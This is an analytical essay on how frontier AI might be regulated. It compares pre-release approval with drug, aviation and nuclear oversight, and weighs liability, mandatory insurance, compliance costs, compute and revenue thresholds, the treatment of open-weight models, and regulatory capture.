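Officials would be under less pressure to delay the leading AI companies' models than they were to delay drugs. When the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, Sam Altman told the public the same day that it was bad news, and the full launch followed within two weeks. Officials also worry constantly about falling behind China. A startup waiting for clearance would find it much harder to draw attention to a delay, as would patients who might have benefited from research the delayed model could have done. In the same essay in which he asks for a new approval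 power over AI, Amodei recognizes the harm that delay can do in medicine. He complains that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulators in America and Europe, and worries that AI will overwhelm a system built on the assumption that most candidate drugs fail.

### Where the analogies weaken

A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a developer can change a model's safeguards, its tools and the instructions it runs under in an afternoon. Drug reviewers also have a fairly definite question to answer, such as whether a pill lowers blood pressure in adults. Reviewers of a general-purpose model have to consider anything people might do with it, including deliberate attempts to defeat its safeguards, whereas very few airline passengers try to sabotage the plane.

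Measurement is a harder problem. Aircraft designers aim to keep catastrophic failures of any critical system below one in a billion flight hours, and they can estimate the odds from physics and the failure rates of parts. Nobody can make a similar calculation of the chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic. METR's reviewers had unusual access to Anthropic's evidence and could still offer only a best guess. The FAA also learned much of what it knows from crashes that each killed a few hundred people at most, whereas rules for catastrophic AI risk are meant to prevent the accidents regulators would otherwise learn from. An approval could still rule out the dangers that testers know how to look for, but it would provide less information about safety than an aircraft's type certificate does.

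Long reviews are also a bigger problem for frontier models. A drug or an airliner may sell for decades, so several years of review use up only part of its life. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, and a review as long as the FAA's would outlast several generations of models. Most developers can tolerate a 30-day review if it really ends after 30 days.

The nuclear comparison may overstate the likely costs. When the rules changed, reactor owners had to rebuild structures after already borrowing billions of dollars. A developer whose model fails a test can often add safeguards or limit who can use it, which is usually far cheaper than retraining. The comparison would fit better if a government required permission before training, when the developer had committed money to a huge computing cluster but could not yet show what the model would do.

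The strongest reason to check before release is that some releases cannot be undone. The FAA can ground a fleet, and pharmacies can return a drug. A section 8 order would cover modified copies of a dangerous model and bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer distribute it. But if the developer had published the trained parameters, strangers in other countries could keep running their own copies, and the Secretary of Commerce would have no one to serve with the order.

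## Liability and insurance in place of an agency

Governments can also let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm that follows. Existing law already does some of this. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counts a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. More than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in. Some critics of AI regulation would rather strengthen this legal pressure than create a new agency.

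### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its model causes, no matter how careful it was. Courts have long applied strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and the developer can lower that chance by paying for better tests and safeguards.

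| Spending on precautions | Chance of the accident | Expected damage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $20 million | $20 million |
| $4 million | 1% | $10 million | $14 million |
| $8 million | 0.5% | $5 million | $13 million |
| $16 million | 0.4% | $4 million | $20 million |

A developer that never has to pay for accidents will spend nothing on safety. Under strict liability, it bears the total cost of precautions and accidents, so it spends $8 million, which minimizes that total. A negligence rule leads to the same choice if courts treat $8 million as reasonable care, because a developer that spends that much owes nothing after an accident, while spending only $4 million would expose it to another $10 million in expected damages.

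Under negligence, the victims bear the remaining $5 million of expected damage. They also have to prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when the company holds the evidence and the industry has not settled what counts as careful testing. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness and gives the developer a reason to take precautions that no court would think to ask about, including not releasing the model. But a developer that pays for every accident and collects only part of a model's benefits may hold back models that would do more good than harm.

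Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that if courts see AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Congress could impose it by statute, as Paul Ohm of Georgetown University urged at a September hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

### Why liability is harder to capture

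The conservative columnist Erick Erickson argues for liability in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He says audits are fixed costs that a large company can easily absorb but a startup cannot, whereas liability scales with the harm a product does. A chatbot with a thousand users will usually injure fewer people than one with a billion, so its maker will owe less.

Courts are also hard to capture. A company can spend years cultivating an agency's staff, but a jury disbands after one case. The plaintiff's lawyer often works for a share of the damages and cannot expect a job with the defendant.

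Both arguments have limits. A startup may spend millions on lawyers in a case it wins, so some of the cost of liability is fixed too. Catastrophic harm also doesn't depend much on a company's size, since a ten-person company's model could help someone make a virus. Although companies can't easily lobby juries, they can lobby the legislatures that write liability law, and a single exemption could protect them from every jury in the state.

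### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Liability works badly when a company could cause more damage than it could pay for. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

A developer worth $3 billion might have a model with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year and halves the chance would prevent $50 million of that, so it is well worth having. But the company can't lose more than its $3 billion, so its owners would be spending $10 million to cut their expected loss by only $1.5 million, from $3 million to $1.5 million. Strict liability doesn't fix this, because the company still couldn't pay more than $3 billion in damages.

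The leading developers are worth far more than that, but much of their value comes from profits investors expect in the future, which a catastrophe could wipe out before any victim got to court. The problem is still worst among small companies. Liability therefore puts the most pressure on incumbents, which should reassure people worried about entrenchment, but it barely deters a startup with a dangerous model and little money.

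### Proving who caused it

Several companies may contribute to the same accident. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open-weight model hosted in someone else's cloud. If the agent harms another company, the victim could blame the developer, the cloud provider, the business or the user who gave the agent its task. Lorica wonders how anyone would tell a problem with the model from a mistake by the company deploying it.

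Courts have some ways to assign liability when fault is hard to prove or to divide among defendants. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining its software. Courts can also hold defendants jointly and severally liable, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of them and leaves the defendants to divide the cost among themselves. These methods work less well for a biological attack, where an AI developer could argue that the attacker would have found the same instructions in a library.

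Lawsuits are also slow. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in 1989, and the US Supreme Court did not decide the punitive damages until 2008. A late judgment can still encourage care if managers expect it, but those who plan to leave before it arrives have less reason to worry.

### What mandatory insurance would add

If the law required the $3 billion developer to carry $40 billion of insurance, a fair premium, before the insurer's expenses and profit, would be about $40 million a year, or $20 million with the safeguard in place. The company would now save $20 million in premiums by spending $10 million, so it would buy the safeguard.

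This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard exists and is effective. If it can't, the premium is the same with or without the safeguard, and insurance may make the company more careless, an effect called moral hazard.

Texas did something similar in the early 2000s, when it began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds because some had gone bankrupt and left the state to plug their wells. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that about 6% of producers left the market almost immediately, and that environmental outcomes then improved sharply. A critic could call this entrenchment, since the producers that left were mostly small, but they also tended to have worse environmental records, and some had probably survived only because someone else would pay for the cleanup.

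Insurers would find AI catastrophes much harder to price than abandoned wells. A car insurer learns from millions of accidents a year, but there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from, and insurers would learn little from a long period without one. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe would be 98% if the annual risk were one in 1,000, and 99.8% if it were one in 10,000. An insurer could hardly tell the two risks apart after two such decades, yet the fair premium would be ten times higher for the first. Insurers also rely on their customers' accidents happening at different times, and a flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims on the same day.

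### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the fullest case for insurance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the subject but did not fund the research.

The article examines when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. It finds less potential where a product harms its own customers, because they can take their business elsewhere, and more where a rare disaster harms outsiders. Insurance looks promising for frontier AI on this test. Developers may lack the assets to pay for a catastrophe, they are racing for market share, and they bear the full cost of safety research that also benefits their rivals. Young companies also tend to have overconfident founders.

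Trout doesn't expect the market to provide the right insurance on its own, and recommends a narrow mandate requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its policyholders), would cover all of these developers. The mandate would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer could otherwise meet the requirement by insuring itself.

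A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut by setting premiums too low, as insurers in other industries have sometimes done. It could also pay for safety research for all its members, much as American car insurers jointly fund crash tests. And because the members of a mutual share each other's losses, each has a reason to want the others to be careful.

The weakness is that the leading developers would own the company that sets the price of a new rival's mandatory insurance. Trout calls regulating insurers more or less a solved problem. That may be true of car insurance, but this insurer would be a monopoly owned by a handful of competing AI companies. It would need close public supervision, and whoever supervised its prices would have to understand the risks almost as well as the insurer did.

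### The nuclear industry's cap

In the 1950s, American utilities and reactor makers would not build nuclear plants while a single accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would jointly cover only $60 million per plant. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million in government coverage and capped everyone's combined liability for an accident at the total, $560 million.

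Later amendments shifted most of the burden to the industry. Each site now carries about $500 million of insurance from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more, every American reactor owner contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, even if it had no part in the accident. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. The law caps liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage.

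The arrangement also simplifies lawsuits. The insurance covers anyone liable for the accident, including suppliers, so victims don't have to work out which company was at fault to be paid. In a serious release of radiation, the companies give up most of their usual defences, which brings the rule close to strict liability. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

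Critics call the cap a subsidy, because without it operators would have to insure against larger accidents or risk losing everything. They are right in principle, but economists disagree widely about the amount. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The estimates differ mainly because nobody knows the odds of a very bad accident.

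Even when the law does not cap a company's liability, the company can pay only what it has. Japanese law made the operator of the Fukushima plant liable without limit, but the company could not pay for the 2011 disaster, and the government bailed it out and took control of it. In 2016 officials put the total cost at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion.

The shared second layer is the part most worth copying for AI, because it raises far more money than the private insurers do and gives every operator a stake in the others' safety. But about 95 reactors contribute to it, whereas five AI developers would each have to promise more than $3 billion to raise the same $16 billion. Even that is less than half of the cover in the example above. Insurance also did not replace an agency in the nuclear industry, where federal regulators license and inspect every reactor.

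### Bills that would expand liability

None of the main American proposals had become law by early December 2026. They differ in whom they cover and how much a victim would have to prove:

- The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people bring product-liability claims over AI systems in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. A company that merely deployed the system could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains. The advocacy group behind Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* supports the bill.
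- Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill would expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, even for reputational injury and psychological anguish (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*).
- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports.
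- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from their agents, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- Illinois' HB 5044 would make chatbot providers strictly liable for harm their chatbots cause. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, testified for it.

Before introducing the bill, Hawley described his plan as liability for "reckless" design and deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, so that standard would be less demanding of developers than ordinary negligence. Roll Call reports that most of his Republican colleagues at the September hearing were more worried about falling behind China.

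The strictest proposal is the model legislation in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It would make developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Deployers and users would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to shift the cost to them. A developer that released an open-weight model would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving modified copies. The summary doesn't mention compulsory insurance, without which a developer with few assets would have little to lose.

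The EU has gone further than Congress. A new directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, makes it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

### Shields for developers who meet a standard

Other bills would give developers conditional protection from lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis' RISE Act covers AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. To qualify, developers would have to publish their models' specifications, and the professionals would remain responsible for their own advice. Lummis said this protection was not blanket immunity, PYMNTS reports. California's SB 813 would offer some protection to companies that pass a licensed outside review.

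A shield of this kind is similar to a negligence rule. In the earlier example, a developer that spent $8 million on precautions owed nothing after an accident, because it had met the standard of care. A shield lets a developer know the standard in advance, which is useful to a small company that can't risk guessing what a jury will think. But if the standard is too low, no court can correct it after an accident.

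The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) set a very low standard for developers. A developer that published a transparency report and a safety protocol it had written itself, and followed the protocol before release, would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms began at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so a developer that was careless but not reckless could have been held liable for 99 deaths but not for 100. The Future of Life Institute uses almost the same threshold but makes liability stricter above it.

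*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes how OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which would make developers liable for certain harms to children. This is some evidence against Erickson's suggestion that Anthropic prefers audits because liability would cost it money, although opposing a liability shield backed by a rival costs less than asking for strict liability.

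In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's liability shield and had testified for the bill because of its other provisions, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page.

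## How compliance costs favour large companies

Erick Erickson objects that startups can't absorb the cost of audits as large companies can. His objection applies to any rule that costs every company about the same, because that cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose the safety staff, tests, lawyers and auditors that a rule requires cost $5 million a year. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.025% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 10%.

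Some compliance costs grow with the size of the company. A developer with more users, for instance, will probably have more incidents to investigate. If these costs equal a share v of revenue, the total burden is F/R + v, and only the first term is larger for small companies.

A fixed cost also raises the size a company has to reach to survive. A startup that keeps 20 cents of every dollar of sales after its other costs needs an extra $25 million in sales to pay for a rule that costs $5 million to follow. Some founders who would have expected to break even without the rule won't expect to with it, so they won't start a company.

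### Raising rivals' costs

A large company may even profit from a rule that costs it money. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company that cuts prices to drive out competitors loses money now in the hope of earning it back later. If its competitors' products become more expensive instead, it can gain at once, because customers switch to it or prices rise across the market.

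A dispute in the coal industry shows how a cost imposed on every company might favour large ones. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small mining company accused the miners' union and the large mining companies of agreeing on high wages for the whole industry to push small mines out. The large mines would have had to pay those wages too, but they used more machinery and fewer workers for each ton of coal, so a wage rise added less to their costs.

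Suppose an AI developer with $20 billion in revenue competes with ten small ones that have $50 million each, and a new rule costs every company $5 million a year. Two of the small companies close. If the large one gains half of their combined $100 million in sales and keeps 20% of that as profit, it earns another $10 million. After its own compliance costs, it is $5 million better off, even if it didn't want the rule.

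The large developer benefits only if the small companies have to comply. If the rule exempted all ten, the large developer would just lose $5 million a year.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best recent evidence on digital rules comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits what companies of any size can do with the personal data of people in the EU. The maximum fine is 4% of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger, so a company with €5 million in annual revenue could in theory be fined four times that amount.

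*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracks which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used in 2018 for jobs such as placing advertisements and measuring their audiences. The data come from repeated visits to each site through a connection that appeared to be in France. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the sites' use of these vendors had fallen by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, driven by Google and Facebook.

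The law did not require websites to favour Google, but they wanted to reduce their legal risk. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a large vendor may have looked like the safer partner, or may have had the better product.

By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared, except in advertising, where sites still used 6% fewer vendors and the market was still 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and many sites may have gone back to their old habits once they noticed, so the recovery is weak evidence that this kind of damage heals by itself. Vendor use had also been growing for years, which could hide part of a lasting drop. The sudden change in the week of the deadline is much easier to attribute to the law than later changes are.

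*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found far larger effects among 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store, tracked from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. The remaining new apps had more users on average, as one would expect if a fixed cost had raised the number of users an app needed to break even. Many of the missing apps would probably have been popular, since the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total.

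The app exits are hard to attribute to GDPR. Google began a large purge of low-quality apps from its store in late 2017, and because GDPR applied to any app with European users, the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. The fall in new apps is better evidence, since it happened on Apple's store too. On both stores the fall began before the law took effect, which Janßen and colleagues attribute to developers anticipating it.

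They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, so it may understate the damage, but its results suggest a loss well below a third of all apps.

Investors also seem to have reacted. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found that after the law took effect, European technology companies raised money less often and in smaller amounts, compared with companies in the United States and elsewhere. New companies and those that relied on data were affected most.

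A follow-up by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, compared American and European investors. Deals in the EU led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to deals in the United States, and the amounts invested fell by 13.2%. For European investors the estimated falls were 13.0% and 4.5%, neither statistically significant. The larger American retreat suggests that uncertainty mattered as well as compliance costs, which alone should have made both groups pull back about equally from the same startups. An investor on another continent finds it harder to judge whether a startup is complying. American investors also became more likely to join deals that Europeans led.

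### French companies with 49 employees

Legislators can exempt small companies, but an exemption also gives companies a reason to stay small. In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow more elaborate layoff procedures, among other duties. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen measured the effect on patents in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023).

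Larger companies are more likely to innovate, but the share of innovating companies dropped sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. When demand from export markets grew, companies just below the threshold increased their patenting much less than others did. The economists fitted a model to these data and estimated that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduced innovation in the French economy by a little over 5%. The loss was in minor improvements, because a company with a major invention could expect to grow well past the threshold, which made the extra duties worth accepting.

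A similar threshold would probably distort frontier AI less. Suppose a developer with $490 million in revenue could sell another $20 million, but crossing a $500 million threshold would add $5 million a year in compliance costs. At a 20% profit margin, the extra sales would bring in only $4 million in profit, so the developer might hold back. But a company that doubles its revenue every year would have no good reason to hold back, because it would reach the threshold within weeks, and staying below it would mean giving up hundreds of millions in sales to save $5 million.

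### Whom the AI rules cover

Supporters of frontier AI rules reply that these rules exempt small companies. Frazier notes that Amodei makes this argument for SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (*How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, 2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defends the FRONTIER Act the same way, saying that it covers only a handful of companies (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). SB 53's legislative findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

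| Rule | Training compute | Financial threshold for the main duties | $5 million a year at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year | 1% of revenue |
| RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Same as SB 53 | 1% of revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | 1.5% of AI spending |
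| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessor | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | 0.15% of AI spending |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year | 1% of revenue or 0.5% of research spending |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None | No minimum |

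New York copied California's revenue threshold when it amended its law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The law takes effect in January 2027. It does not treat companies that only use other developers' models, or build products on them, as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

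The smallest company that would need a yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act spends an average of $333 million a year on AI, so a $5 million compliance cost would add 1.5%. Investors who provide $333 million a year are unlikely to withdraw over another $5 million. The same cost could be 30% of the company's revenue, which might be only $17 million a year, but spending is a better measure for a company funded by investors. Oddly, under the bill's revenue test, a laboratory that had spent billions on frontier models but had nothing to sell yet would not count as large.

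A developer that passes the compute threshold but not the financial one still has some duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to publish a basic report on each new model and report incidents, and it would face the same maximum fines as Google. By contrast, the amended text from the New York State Senate reserves fines for large frontier developers. It also requires them to pay "pro rata shares" of the running costs of the state office that oversees them. The clause does not specify whether a company's share depends on its revenue. If each company paid the same amount, this would be one more fixed cost, though only for companies with over $500 million in revenue.

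The fixed-cost objection is strongest against the EU's AI Act, which has no financial threshold for models with systemic risk. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, roughly what a developer could get in 2025. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations would then take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. A $5 million compliance bill would be more than a third of the training cost. The Act's drafters wanted small companies to have simpler ways to comply, but did not exempt them.

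### What compliance might cost

Few real estimates exist to compare with the hypothetical $5 million. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several language models how much work New York's original RAISE bill would require. Their estimates ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At $300 an hour, the highest comes to $840,000. A language model's guess is weak evidence, and such figures are more informative about the cost of paperwork than the cost of testing.

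The European Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the AI Act's requirements for a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average €170,000 system. Checking that the system complied might cost another €3,000 to €7,500. But a company with no quality-management system might have to spend up to €330,000 to set one up. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, combined such figures and warned that a small business could face a bill of €400,000. Researchers who had worked on the official estimate objected that many companies already had such a system, so the disagreement was about how many small companies would have to pay this fixed cost.

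Estimates for California's 2018 privacy law suggest that compliance costs large companies less per employee. Consultants told the state that a company with fewer than 20 employees would initially spend about $50,000 to comply, and one with more than 500 would spend about $2 million. That is $5,000 per employee at a company of ten and $200 per employee at a company of 10,000.

Disclosure alone would probably cost a frontier developer well under $5 million a year, since the leading companies already write most of the required documents. A compulsory delay could cost much more. A company that spends $333 million a year spends about $27 million every 30 days, so a month's delay could cost it more than disclosure even if only a quarter of its work stopped.

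### Why a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

At the prices above, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $35 million after four years and $9 million after eight. By then, companies far behind the frontier could exceed the compute threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes this as perhaps the most common criticism of SB 1047's compute threshold, and the reason legislators added a cost threshold to the bill.

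The same threshold can also miss dangerous models. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047 but beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. Models of this type give better answers when they use more computing power on each one, and the usual thresholds do not count computing power used after training.

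Measuring the computing power used to train a model is difficult. States could differ on whether to include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or whether to count part of a training run twice if it fails and engineers repeat it. The same model could then count as a frontier model in one state but not in another. A company near the threshold would have a reason to choose the method that kept it below.

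The version of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. It would require the department to consider raising them at least every two years. Officials would have to take better algorithms into account, but these let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold. Only Congress could extend the Act's full duties to a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

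The restriction makes sense because an agency that could lower its own thresholds could extend its authority to thousands of companies without a vote, and no startup could be sure of staying exempt. California's approach seems better. By January 2027, and annually after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions in SB 53. It can suggest a change in either direction, but the legislature decides. In the bill's findings, the legislature already concedes that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

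### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base a law's coverage on the company, for example by applying it to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. A company's yearly budget is easier for officials to follow than the details of its training runs, and it changes more slowly than the technology. A company that spends that much could also afford the $5 million, which would be at most 0.5% of its research budget.

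Their approach would also cover dangers that don't come from any single model. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Rules that apply to one model at a time can easily miss both.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company could not easily evade the spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers. They admit that they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities spread to companies well below the threshold. Their proposal therefore solves the competition problem fairly well, but it solves the safety problem only while dangerous models remain expensive to build.

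The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework already combine the two approaches, using computing power to identify the models and financial criteria to decide which developers have the heaviest duties.

### Costs that reach exempt companies

Frazier reports that startups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them, but he gives no figures. An exempt company can still pay indirectly if it buys access to a model from a developer that has to comply. The effect is tiny if the rule costs little. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue passed on the full $5 million cost of complying to its customers, a startup that spent $1 million a year on access would pay $250 more. Delaying a new model's release would hurt more, since every company that had planned a product around the model would also have to wait.

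Customers can also impose requirements that the law does not. After GDPR, websites dropped small vendors without anyone ordering them to. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might likewise prefer one with a published safety framework and a clean audit, or ask a startup for the same documents. Legislators would find this hard to prevent, because the hospital's choice would be reasonable.

### Open-weight developers

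Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, let a startup build a product without depending on an incumbent for access. Rules that discouraged developers from releasing them would harm competition well beyond the developers.

Many safety duties depend on the developer keeping control of its model. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse, tighten its safeguards and cut off a customer. An open-weight developer can do none of this for copies that other people run. It therefore could not comply with a duty to monitor every user, while a company that sells access could comply at some expense.

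The disclosure laws mostly avoid this problem. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of a model's parameters as an example of a substantial modification, so a developer that had been selling access to a model and then published it would have to write a new report. That seems reasonable because the release can't be reversed, and the report wouldn't cost much. An approval scheme would be harder on open-weight models, because testers would have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. But that reflects a real difference in risk, so at least some of the extra burden is fair.

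Small companies that adapt open-weight models face a different risk, which is being classed as frontier developers. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add the computing power used for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) to that of the original training run. On a careless reading, a two-person company that spent an afternoon adapting a very large model could count as a frontier developer. SB 53 rules that out fairly clearly, because it covers only those who have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power themselves. The FRONTIER Act's definition is looser. A court would probably read it the same way, but a two-person company can't afford the lawsuit needed to find out. The EU's rule is clearer. Under guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computing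 power.

Open-weight developers may also fall below revenue thresholds more often, because they give away their main product. But the American laws and the FRONTIER Act count the revenue of affiliates, so a developer owned by a rich company, such as a large advertising business, would exceed the thresholds even if it earned nothing itself.

### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

Small companies have more to fear from laws about how people use AI than from laws about frontier models, because far more companies use AI than build those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered in early 2025. It would have required written risk plans and impact assessments for AI that influenced decisions in areas such as hiring and banking. They argue that an employer might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's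 algorithm decides who sees the ad.

The EU's AI Act has similar duties for high-risk uses, and most of them were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The technical standards explaining how to comply were late. When that happens, a large company can pay lawyers to prepare for several possible versions, while a small one has to guess or wait.

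The delay was also unfair to companies that had prepared on time. If a company spent €300,000 in 2025 to meet the original deadline, a competitor that had not prepared could put off its own spending for at least another year.

The amendment left the existing duties of general-purpose model developers in force, so the postponement is weak evidence that frontier rules cost too much. It is better evidence that legislators will set a deadline before anyone knows what compliance involves.

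## How companies shape rules and regulators

A large company can profit from a costly rule without having asked for it. Capture is a more serious charge, because it means the company's own efforts moved the rule away from the public interest. People on both sides of the AI debate make this charge freely, and some of them treat any rule that benefits a company as proof of capture.

### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

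Until the 1960s, most economists assumed that governments regulated industries to protect the public. According to Peltzman, work that George Stigler and Claire Friedland began in 1962 showed that regulation often did not do what it was supposed to, such as hold down electricity rates.

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.) One of his examples was the limit on oil imports, which he said cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was roughly $25 for each of about 200 million Americans, which was too little to justify hiring a lobbyist, and most people never learned that they were paying it. The oil companies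 had billions at stake and a strong reason to fund politicians who kept the quota.

Companies could also ask the government for cash, but new competitors would enter the industry for a share. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control who could enter it. Such an industry might also ask the government to fix prices or hold back substitutes. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

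Stigler found that states' limits on trucks fitted the interests of railways and farmers fairly well. But in his other main test, on occupational licensing, more than half of the estimated effects were too weak to distinguish from chance.

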